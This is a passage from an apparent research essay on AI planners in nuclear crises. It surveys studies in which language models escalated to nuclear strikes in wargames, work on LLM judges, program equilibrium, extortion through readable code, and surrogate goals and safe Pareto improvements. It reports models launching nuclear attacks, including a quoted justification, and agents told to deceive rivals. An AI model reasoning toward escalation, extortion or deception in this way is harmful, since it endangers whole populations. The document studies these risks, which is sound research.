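Training texts can't fully explain the Livermore results, however. If the same models played all three versions, their training texts were the same each time, yet they used nuclear weapons only in the third. A fixed disposition to escalate can't fully explain the results either, because it would also have been the same in all three.

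Red's goals explain this change more easily. In the first two versions, Red could decide that a quiet border was good enough. Once it had to settle the dispute on its own terms, a quiet border counted as failure, and the bargaining range shrank or disappeared. Payne's tournament scored only territory, which gave both sides a goal of this kind.

The description of the crisis can also affect escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Payne's scenarios, which Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) called extreme, put the models under similar pressure.

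The three explanations can all be true at once. A goal may lead a model to look for a way to win, and its training may make nuclear threats the first one it generates. In that case, changing either the goal or the training could prevent the escalation.

### Eight nations in 2024

One of the studies that led League and Dawson to expect escalation tested models that are now several generations old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight invented nations over 14 days. In each simulation, the same model played all eight. Every day, each nation could take up to three of 27 actions, from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear attack, and could send any number of messages. Another model, GPT-3.5, then summarized the consequences for everyone. Each simulation began with an invasion,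 a cyberattack, or no incident. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

They gave each action a score, so that they could follow the escalation from day to day:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| No change | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

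All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In some runs, the average score jumped by more than half in a single day, and no pattern would have let an observer predict the jump. But the score also includes nonviolent acts, and fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the simulations without an initial incident, although it took no violent action in any of them.

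Four of the models had been trained on people's ratings of their answers. Two never used nuclear weapons, and in the other two, nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions. Eight nations can take nearly 600 actions in 14 days, so a rate of 0.2 percent means more than one nuclear attack per simulation on average. A planner that makes hundreds of decisions in a crisis would need a far lower rate to be safe.

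The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through that training. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks, or around 20 attacks per simulation. It justified one by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same texts, and they played under nearly the same rules, though GPT-4-Base received a shorter record of the game. So the later training seems to explain most of the difference in their behavior, which is good evidence that a model's disposition matters.

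Rivera and colleagues also reported arms races. Average military capacity rose steadily with every model and every starting point, even though the nations could disarm and would have become more politically stable by doing so. But either of the causes in Richardson's equations, reactions to rivals' arms or standing grievances, could produce that rise. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated more military spending with more security, and a model that did so could keep arming without reacting to a rival. A better test for a race would be to make seven of the nations disarm and see whether the eighth still armed.

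The models' stated reasons do contain some signs of reaction. GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple after Purple acquired nuclear weapons. Its stated aims were to remove the threat and establish Red's dominance in the region. It cited no sign that Purple was about to attack, so this looks closer to Powell's case, in which a side fights now because its rival is getting stronger, than to Schelling's burglar and householder.

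Even in the simulations without an initial incident, the nations had built-in goals, some to change the world order and others to keep it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied agents without conflicting goals, and the first two Livermore versions begin to fill that gap.

Later work has found that models can escalate, but the setting matters a good deal. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but their choices also changed with the scenario.

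RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay of the UK Project on Nuclear Issues, describes a less alarming pattern. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030 and one among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when its survival as a state was at stake. The strikes were usually limited and served military purposes. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining amid severe damage. Keay had found a similar threshold for nuclear use in exercises with human players.

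Keay gave the model selected reading on doctrine, past crises and wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. One might try a similar approach based on Panda and Reddie's diagnosis, and the results fit their explanation. But Keay's simulations also used different scenarios from Payne's and allowed a war to end in stalemate, whereas in Payne's game even a slight lead at the deadline counted as a victory. The article gives no outcome rates, so it is hard to say how much rarer all-out war was, let alone which changes made it rarer.

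### An experiment with one model

League and Dawson propose a way to test their own explanation. Researchers would use a single version of one model and a single scenario, and vary only two things. The players would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, and they would either set their own goals or receive them. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough. Results already exist for three of the four combinations, though from different models and scenarios:

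| | Players set their own goals | Players receive a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-form moves** | First two Livermore versions: no war | Third Livermore version: nuclear use |
| **Menu of moves** | Hardly tested between rivals | Payne: nuclear strikes in nearly every game |

The most informative test would be the missing combination, in which players have a menu but no assigned goal. If they also used nuclear weapons, the menu would be a likely cause. If they did not, the goal would be the better explanation. A menu may suggest nuclear options to a player that would not have thought of them, or it may leave out a compromise that the player would have proposed. Jensen and colleagues recommend checking for such omissions. The Livermore runs already suggest that free-form moves are not enough to prevent nuclear use, since players in the third version could have written any compromise.

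Comparing planners that have a goal with planners that have none could still be too crude. "Resolve the dispute on your own terms" leaves little room for compromise, while "keep the border quiet at the lowest cost" might produce even more restraint than no goal at all. The difference between two goals matters more to anyone writing a planner's objective than the difference between a goal and none.

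An experiment with one model also can't separate the model's disposition from the influence of its training texts. To do that, researchers could train copies of a model on different material, for instance by adding many texts on how wars end to one copy's training, and put the copies through the same crisis. League and Dawson's next steps are to change historical scenarios gradually to find out when a model stops repeating history, and then to check whether the results hold for other models.

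### The model that judges the moves

When players write their own moves, the way those moves are judged may also cause escalation. Fixed rules can determine what a move chosen from a menu does, but someone has to judge the results of a free-form move, and that judge may be another language model. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways in which wargames that use language models can fail, because the models' words determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game.

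Suppose A's planner writes that it will move two brigades to the border for an exercise. The judge reports that B's satellites have seen preparations for an invasion, so B calls up its reserves. The judge then tells A that B is mobilizing for war. Each planner has made a fairly modest move, and the judge's exaggerations have caused most of the escalation. Changing from a menu to free-form moves in League and Dawson's experiment could therefore also change who decides what happens, unless the same judge ruled on both kinds of move.

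*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how consistently AI judges rule on the same actions, using 378 actions from nine games about a security incident involving AI agents. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the judge's ruling could change whether an action succeeded. Judging the same actions again changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when the judge started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 percent when the judge set the difficulty freely.

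If each action has a 15 percent chance of a different outcome on another run, a crisis of 20 actions has a 96 percent chance of at least one different outcome. Even at 4 percent per action, the chance is 56 percent. In Epstein's games, a changed ruling did not affect later moves because the players were following a script. Two planners would respond to the new ruling and to each other's responses, so one changed outcome could change the rest of the crisis.

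Total scores may hide such changes. When a panel of four AI judges replaced the rulebook, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8. Epstein's results show that judges can be inconsistent, but don't show that they lean toward escalation. Matlin's paper is an argument rather than an experiment. It concludes that nobody should use these games to inform military plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin would use them only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

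### Role-players and optimizers

A strategic planner has an objective by definition, so the third Livermore version is the closest of the three to a crisis between planners. The restraint in the first two versions came from players that could choose their own objectives. A government can't count on the same restraint from a planner unless the government writes an objective that gives the planner a reason to hold back.

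Language models may also be poor stand-ins for planners that optimize. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the model advises the only side with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource. If that side launches, it wins, and nobody can retaliate. A planner that optimized only for winning would recommend a launch in any language. A model whose advice changes between English and Japanese must be responding to something besides the chance of winning, perhaps by imitating how texts in each language portray advisers.

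*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which tests six models in two simple games, notes that earlier studies consistently found language models departing from equilibrium play, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Such departures are not always bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two games, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better when neither betrays than when both do. When the game is played only once, the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, so a player that departs from it is cooperating. Some of the restraint in games between language models could likewise come from a failure to optimize, and a more capable planner might not show it.

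League and Dawson suggest comparing language models with the best possible play. They mention that Jon Wetzel and colleagues have begun to do this using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves lead to the best results. The comparison could also help separate the three explanations. If a model strikes when striking is the best strategy, the rules are enough to explain it. If it strikes when holding back is the best strategy, the cause must be in the model or its training. The comparison requires a game with a clear score, so it would be easier with Payne's tournament than with the first two Livermore versions, where the players had no set objective.

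Older computer programs give some reason to worry about optimizers too. Rivera and colleagues cite research that found nuclear use more likely in heavily automated wargames. One hypothesis is that the programs did not adequately account for considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of killing. If so, the fault was in the programs' objective, and a better optimizer with the same objective would make the same mistake more reliably.

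## Planners that can read each other's code

In the wargames, each model had to guess its rival's next move from earlier moves and messages. But a planner is software, so two governments could in principle show each other the code that will make their decisions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes this kind of situation as a game in which each side submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither side could do better by submitting a different one.

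The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is harder than in the stag hunt because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The payoffs below come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

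If neither side can see the other's code, both attack and get 1. Now suppose both submit a program that holds fire if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The texts match, so both hold fire and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, and B gets 1 by attacking or 0 by holding fire. B therefore has no reason to change its program, and neither does A.

This works only if the two texts match exactly. In a podcast interview (AXRP, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space would break the match, as would writing "if the programs differ, attack, otherwise hold fire," which means the same thing. Rival defense ministries that wrote their planners separately would never produce identical code, so these programs would attack each other even if both governments wanted peace.

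Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in an early programming tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words, and that the winner contained such words but betrayed its opponents anyway.

### Proving that the other side will hold fire

A more robust program bases its choice on what the rival's code will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. One version holds fire if it can prove that the other program will too, and otherwise attacks, which makes it hard to exploit.

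When two such programs meet, their reasoning seems circular. A's program needs a proof about B's, but B's behavior depends on whether it finds a proof about A's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both programs hold fire" had a proof, each program would find that the other was going to hold fire, and so would hold fire too. The code alone is enough to prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself then has a proof, so both programs find it and hold fire. Extra spaces or reordered sentences in the code don't change this result.

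No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a version of the theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length. These programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory of these programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof.

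The outcome depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose a planner attacks if it can prove that its rival will attack, and otherwise holds fire. Two copies of this planner attack each other, because the argument from Löb's theorem works just as well with "both programs attack." This happens even though the rule sounds more peaceful, since the planner holds fire by default and a government could describe it as purely defensive. Whatever the programs try to prove about each other is self-fulfilling. As Oesterheld explained to AXRP, the logic is the same whichever move is the good one.

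Barasz and colleagues also designed a program that exploits rivals that never retaliate. It holds fire only if it can prove both that the rival will hold fire against it and that the rival would attack a program that always attacks. A state is left in peace only if its planner would retaliate, which is close to the ordinary logic of deterrence.

### Simulating the other side

Running the rival's program may be easier than proving things about it. A planner could run the rival's program against its own and copy whatever the rival's program does. If both planners do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither reaches a decision.

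Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by adding a little randomness. With a small probability ε, the program holds fire without looking at the rival. Otherwise it simulates the rival and copies its move. The chain of simulations now has a chance ε of stopping at every level. If ε is 5 percent, the chain has 19 simulations on average and about a 0.6 percent chance of continuing past 100. The program at the bottom holds fire and each program above copies the one below it, so both sides always hold fire.

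If a rival always attacks, this program holds fire with probability ε. With the payoffs above, the rival gets 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε, on average. It could get 3 by cooperating, so attacking leaves it worse off as long as ε is below two-thirds. If ε is 5 percent, the attacker averages 1.15.

A smaller ε gives an attacker less chance to exploit the planner but makes the chain of simulations longer. If each level takes one minute, the simulation takes about 19 minutes on average with an ε of 5 percent and more than an hour and a half with an ε of 1 percent. That could be too slow in a crisis. Oesterheld suggested that software could recognize the repeating pattern and skip most of the steps, at least when both programs are simple.

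Oesterheld also proved that a program that looks for proofs and one that simulates its opponent will hold fire against each other, so two governments wouldn't need to agree on a method in advance. The exact-match program, however, attacks all the others.

With three powers, simulation can again go on without end, because each program has to simulate two rivals. At an ε of 5 percent, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulations go. Three nuclear rivals would need a source of random numbers that all of them trusted. Cooper and colleagues showed that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve everything that exact matching can.

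### Almost anything can be stable

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these games, much like the ones for repeated games. Any outcome the sides can produce is stable for some set of programs, provided it gives each side at least as much as that side can guarantee itself when the others try to hurt it as much as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side can guarantee itself 1 by attacking, so mutual restraint, which gives both 3, is possible. So is a lopsided arrangement that Oesterheld described to AXRP, in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. Suppose B never attacks while A attacks 40 percent of the time, as might happen with border raids. A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B accepts this because A's program will attack every time if B submits any other program, which would leave B with at most 1. A could attack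 as often as two times in three, at which point B would get 1 and lose nothing by refusing.

In the territorial dispute, every settlement in the bargaining range is stable for some pair of programs. Planners that can read each other's code can make any of these settlements binding, but reading the code doesn't help them choose between one that gives A 0.51 and one that gives A 0.74.

Nuclear weapons greatly widen the range of stable outcomes, so readable code can support extortion as well as mutual restraint. If A can destroy B's cities, B can guarantee itself very little, and A's program could demand the whole territory and a yearly payment. As long as B's program complies, A never has to bear the losses from a nuclear war.

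The theorem also doesn't cover how the two sides arrive at compatible programs. If B submitted an extortionate program too, both sides would carry out their threats, as in a commitment race where both commit too early.

### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

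In the reading test, models saw the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so that a label like "TitForTat" couldn't give the answer away, and o4-mini was still right 84 percent of the time. Mistral Small got only 40 percent of the original programs right when it answered immediately, but 80 percent when it reasoned step by step first. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

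These models are now old, and newer ones would presumably do better, but 84 percent wouldn't be good enough for a crisis. If two planners each independently mistook a peaceful program for a hostile one 16 percent of the time and attacked when they did, both would hold fire in only about 71 percent of cases. The test was also fairly easy in that the strategies responded only to past moves, so the models never had to predict a program that was itself reading code.

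In the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's last one. One type of player was told only to maximize its own score, another was also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third was told to deceive where that would help. Each pairing played ten runs of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a game in which players collect colored coins on a grid and can take each other's.

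The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative players, who lost a little to the other two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate evolution, in which types that score above average become more common. In the coin game, the players that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive players was stable. This fits the folk theorem, under which good and bad outcomes can both last.

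It's less clear that readable code produced the cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and came to rely on rules like tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and doesn't require reading any code. Repeated play can support cooperation by itself, as it did with the pricing programs, but a nuclear crisis may have only a first stage. A clearer test would compare the same models with and without access to each other's code, in a game they play once.

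### Binding both sides or neither

Readable code lets each side bind itself without the other's consent, which makes extortion possible. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried a device that binds agents only by mutual consent. In each turn, every agent proposes a move for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must all carry out their proposals; otherwise, each is free to choose any move.

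Each agent learned by trial and error to maximize its own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma where each side lost 1 point if both cooperated and 2 if both betrayed, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it nearly every time. Whenever the commitment failed, they betrayed each other. Ordinary learning agents without the device soon settled on betrayal. The agents with the device also learned to reject any deal in which the other side proposed to betray them, so an opponent that always proposed betrayal gained nothing from the device.

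In another game, no single-turn deal was good for both sides. If one side gave way and the other took advantage, the side that gave way lost 1 and the other gained 2. Otherwise both got 0. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several turns at once, the agents learned to alternate who gave way, which gives each side an average of 0.5 per turn. States sometimes take turns with a prize they can't divide, but without a binding commitment the side that goes first has little reason to hand it over.

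In a further experiment with 2 to 10 agents, the agents agreed to more than 99 percent of joint proposals. But their training also penalized them for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than no deal. A government is unlikely to train its planner to look after a rival's interests, so this result is probably weak evidence about hostile states.

Under these rules, A can't commit to fighting if B refuses to hand over the territory, because B would have to agree to the threat. A can still refuse every deal that gives it less than it expects from a war, so the stronger side keeps its ordinary bargaining power. The main weakness is that the simulation enforces the commitments, while two great powers have nobody to enforce theirs.

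### Which causes of war would remain

Suppose planners could solve the enforcement problem, and could also prove to each other what they know. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asked whether they would still fight. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better.) The essay belongs to a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

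Two of Fearon's causes of war could disappear. The first is private information. In the earlier example, A demanded 0.75 of the territory and risked a war because it didn't know B's costs of fighting. If a B with low costs could prove it, A would demand only 0.65. A could then infer from a lack of proof that B's costs were high, and would demand 0.75. B would accept the demand in either case, so there would be no war.

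However, A would get the whole benefit. Its average result would rise from 0.675 to 0.72, while a B with low costs would get 0.35 from the settlement, the same as it would expect from fighting. B would therefore have no reason to open its files unless A offered it a share of the gain.

B may also have secrets that A could use against it, such as a weakness in its air defenses. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Or B could reveal a secret only after A had bound itself not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, extends the theory of readable programs to cases like this. If agents can make both their disclosures and their commitments conditional in this way, Clifton reports, at least one stable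 outcome always avoids a wasteful conflict.

The other cause that could disappear is the inability to keep promises, which led to war in the examples of the rising power and the lottery.

However well planners can prove what they have committed to, they could still make incompatible commitments, because each will sometimes have to commit before it knows what the other has chosen. Clifton mentions a partial remedy, in which the two sides agree to hold another round of bargaining if their commitments clash. But their commitments about that round could clash too.

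Some planners might also not mind fighting. A spiteful one values its rival's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a second-best outcome. Clifton thinks it unlikely that conflict would have no downside for a system, but milder versions of these preferences still shrink the bargaining range. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain by hurting an opponent even if it also does itself some harm. Payne's tournament, in which each side's gain in territory was the other's loss, scored models in much this way.

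Planners may become able to start a disastrous war before they can inspect each other. Making a planner transparent takes work, and a government that fears falling behind may put that effort into making it stronger instead. Clifton also warns that small improvements might do harm. If planners become somewhat better at making their threats credible, governments may make more threats, and some of those will end in war.

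### Reading a real planner

The programs in this theory are a few lines long. A planner built on a neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no one can tell what it will do by reading them. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output.

A government could try to get around this by putting a short, readable rule on top of the planner, such as "hold fire unless the planner puts the chance of an attack above 90 percent." The rival could read the rule and verify that it contains no trick. But it still couldn't predict when the planner's estimate would exceed 90 percent, which is what it would most need to know in a crisis.

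A rival can simulate a planner even if nobody understands the planner's neural network, but it needs a copy that it can run. It could then try thousands of opening attacks on the copy and choose the one that the planner handles worst. Oesterheld mentioned on the AXRP podcast that trading firms keep their software secret for a similar reason. A simulation can mislead the rival, though, because the real planner will act on secret intelligence and new orders that the copy doesn't have.

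Making the code readable also doesn't solve the earlier problem that A may not run the code it shows. Having the copies inspect each other would protect military secrets better than publishing the code, but each government would have to believe that the other had sent a faithful copy and that only the agreed report left the meeting.

Full transparency between rival states therefore seems unlikely, and partial transparency is more realistic. States are already partly transparent through their constitutions, laws and declared policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probability estimate of which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation stable, and simulated evolution also selected for more cooperation.

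That is encouraging for governments that could reveal a little but not everything. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the worst one side can do to the other is attack, which it would do anyway if neither could see the other's code, so threats add little. In a nuclear crisis, each side can threaten something far worse than it would otherwise do, so a little more transparency might make extortion easier before it makes peace safer.

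## Making threats less harmful when they are carried out

Even extremely capable planners might make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs, as Nicolas Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Some threats would then fail, and the side that made them might carry them out. A small group of researchers has looked for ways to make such outcomes less destructive without changing who demands what or who gives in. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the basic idea in 2016 while working at the center, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year.

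### A harmless thing to threaten

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice changes her values so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because the thought of the sphere horrifies her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she survives. People can't easily change their values like this, but designers could build an AI system with such a goal from the start.

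Suppose B can threaten to bomb A's port unless A pays 10. Bombing the port would cost A 100 and B 5, and A's planner refuses one such threat in five. A's designers then make the planner just as averse to B burning 5 of its own money as to losing the port.

| | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| B threatens to bomb the port | −28 | 7 |
| B threatens to burn its money | −8 | 7 |

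The surrogate goal protects A only from the worst result of extortion, since A still pays as often as before. B does equally well with either threat, so it has no reason to object, but also no reason to switch. A could give B a reason to switch by responding in the same way if B threatens to burn only 4, which would raise B's average to 7.2.

### The same bargaining without the war

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever would have happened otherwise. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the planners reach when they play a game G. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every side i,

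uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty,

where uᵢ is side i's real payoff. Nobody needs to know what Π(G) would have been.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets a representative, here a planner, decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. If both have armies, the payoffs are as follows:

| Both armed | B demands | B yields |
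|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that if both make demands, there is no longer a war and each gets 1. But if only one side has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so neither planner would disarm on its own.

The two governments can do better by ordering both planners to stay unarmed and to treat clashing demands as worth −3 to their own sides, although the real payoff is 1. The planners then face the same four payoffs as before, so they should demand and yield exactly as they would have with armies.

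| What the planners choose | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither side is worse off in any row. Each side gains 4 if the planners were certain to clash, and nothing changes if they were certain not to. If each planner would have demanded the desert one time in four, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

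An ordinary peace deal is harder to reach because the sides may disagree about what they would be giving up. If A is sure that B would yield, A expects 2 and will reject a coin toss for the desert, because the toss is worth only 1 to A. B may be just as sure that A would yield. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in Chicken. Both sides can accept the matching orders despite this disagreement, since each still expects 2 and, if it turns out to be wrong, is better off than it would have been without the orders.

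Each government's order has to depend on the other's, because a government that disarmed unconditionally would invite an invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each government use a program that reads the other's program and sends the army if the two don't match.

They also assume that the planners play two games with the same structure in the same way. This seems reasonable for a planner that considers only payoffs, but less certain for language models, since a few words about price wars were enough to change the prices GPT-4 set.

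### Keeping the demands where they were

The planners must keep treating a harmless clash as if it were a war. If they used its real value of 1, each would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would then get 1, which is worse for a side that would otherwise have received 2.

Governments will know the real value even if their planners don't act on it, so making conflict less harmful may invite more threats. In another kind of safe Pareto improvement, two states agree to accept the result of a simulated war if they can't reach a deal. In the territorial dispute, a real war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. A simulated war avoids the losses, so it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If the two would have settled on 0.55 for A under the threat of a real war, A will now refuse anything below 0.6, and B's expected share falls from 0.45 to 0.4. If B can foresee this, it will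 not sign the agreement.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, gives two possible standards for ruling out such behavior. Under "participation independence", a side demands the same whether or not its rival takes part in the improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the rival would not take part. A planner that asks everyone for 60 percent, but would have asked for only 50 if it had known this, meets the first standard but not the second. DiGiovanni isn't sure which standard rivals would insist on.

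It may help if a government adopts the surrogate goal first and then lets the planner set the demands, because the planner has something to lose from a clash, while a government that knows the clash will be harmless does not. But governments decide which disputes to start and which weapons to buy long before a planner takes over, and Powell's analysis of missile defense suggests that they would press harder if they expected less damage. For states, this seems to be the most serious objection to the approach.

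A poorly chosen substitute can also create new threats. In the port example, if B would lose 50 by bombing, perhaps because its allies would desert it, threatening the port would be worth −2 to B, so it would make no threat. But threatening to burn 5 is worth 7, so with the substitute available, B threatens A. If B would lose only 1 by bombing, threatening the port is worth 7.8, and B keeps doing that. A may not know which case it faces. Baumann (2019) set out to model this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*. He recommends a substitute that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original.

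A could instead commit its planner to ignore all threats. Baumann thinks this might work but is riskier, because it makes threateners worse off and so gives them a reason to punish A for making the commitment. The punishment would harm something that A actually values.

### When each side would choose it

An improvement that helps everyone if everyone uses it may still be risky to offer. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which planners that maximize expected payoffs would each choose such an improvement. The planners use "renegotiation" programs, which make the same demands as the original programs. If the demands clash and both sides use such programs, each proposes outcomes that both would prefer to the conflict, and they adopt one that both proposed.

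Suppose A insists on 0.70 of the territory and B will let it have only 0.55. If they fight, A can expect 0.5 and B 0.25. If A gave in, it would have 0.55, and if B gave in, it would have 0.30. Instead of fighting, each could take the share it would get by giving in, leaving the remaining 0.15 as an empty zone that neither may use. Both would do slightly better than by fighting, and the gain would be far larger if the alternative were nuclear war.

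Without the empty zone, the fallback could give B more than 0.30, and B would then do better by clashing with A than by accepting A's demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that planners can coordinate on an improvement that leaves no side worse off than if it had given in completely. Each planner can offer a set of fallbacks, so they don't have to agree on a single one beforehand.

The result requires that A can check what B's program would have demanded from a rival that offered no fallback. Otherwise, B could raise its demand because the fallback exists. A must also expect that a rival that refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those that do. That expectation might be wrong if rivals judge A by a crude sign, such as whether it uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The proof also assumes that neither side sees the other's commitment before making its own, though DiGiovanni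 reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption.

Without a result like this, the sides may disagree about which improvement to use. In the desert example, they might have to choose between two harmless outcomes for clashing demands, one of which gives A the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a side can accept whichever improvement its rival prefers, since either one removes the war. But if both sides insist on their favorite, they have another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the sides to pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but also tended to make them harder to agree on.

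### Training a model to mind burned money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. The researchers prepared 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, which the model should ignore. The model decided only whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it did.

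The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. Another was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples until it answered both kinds of threat alike. The other two split the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the matching ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. In one of these two, the researchers also trained the model to do the rewriting.

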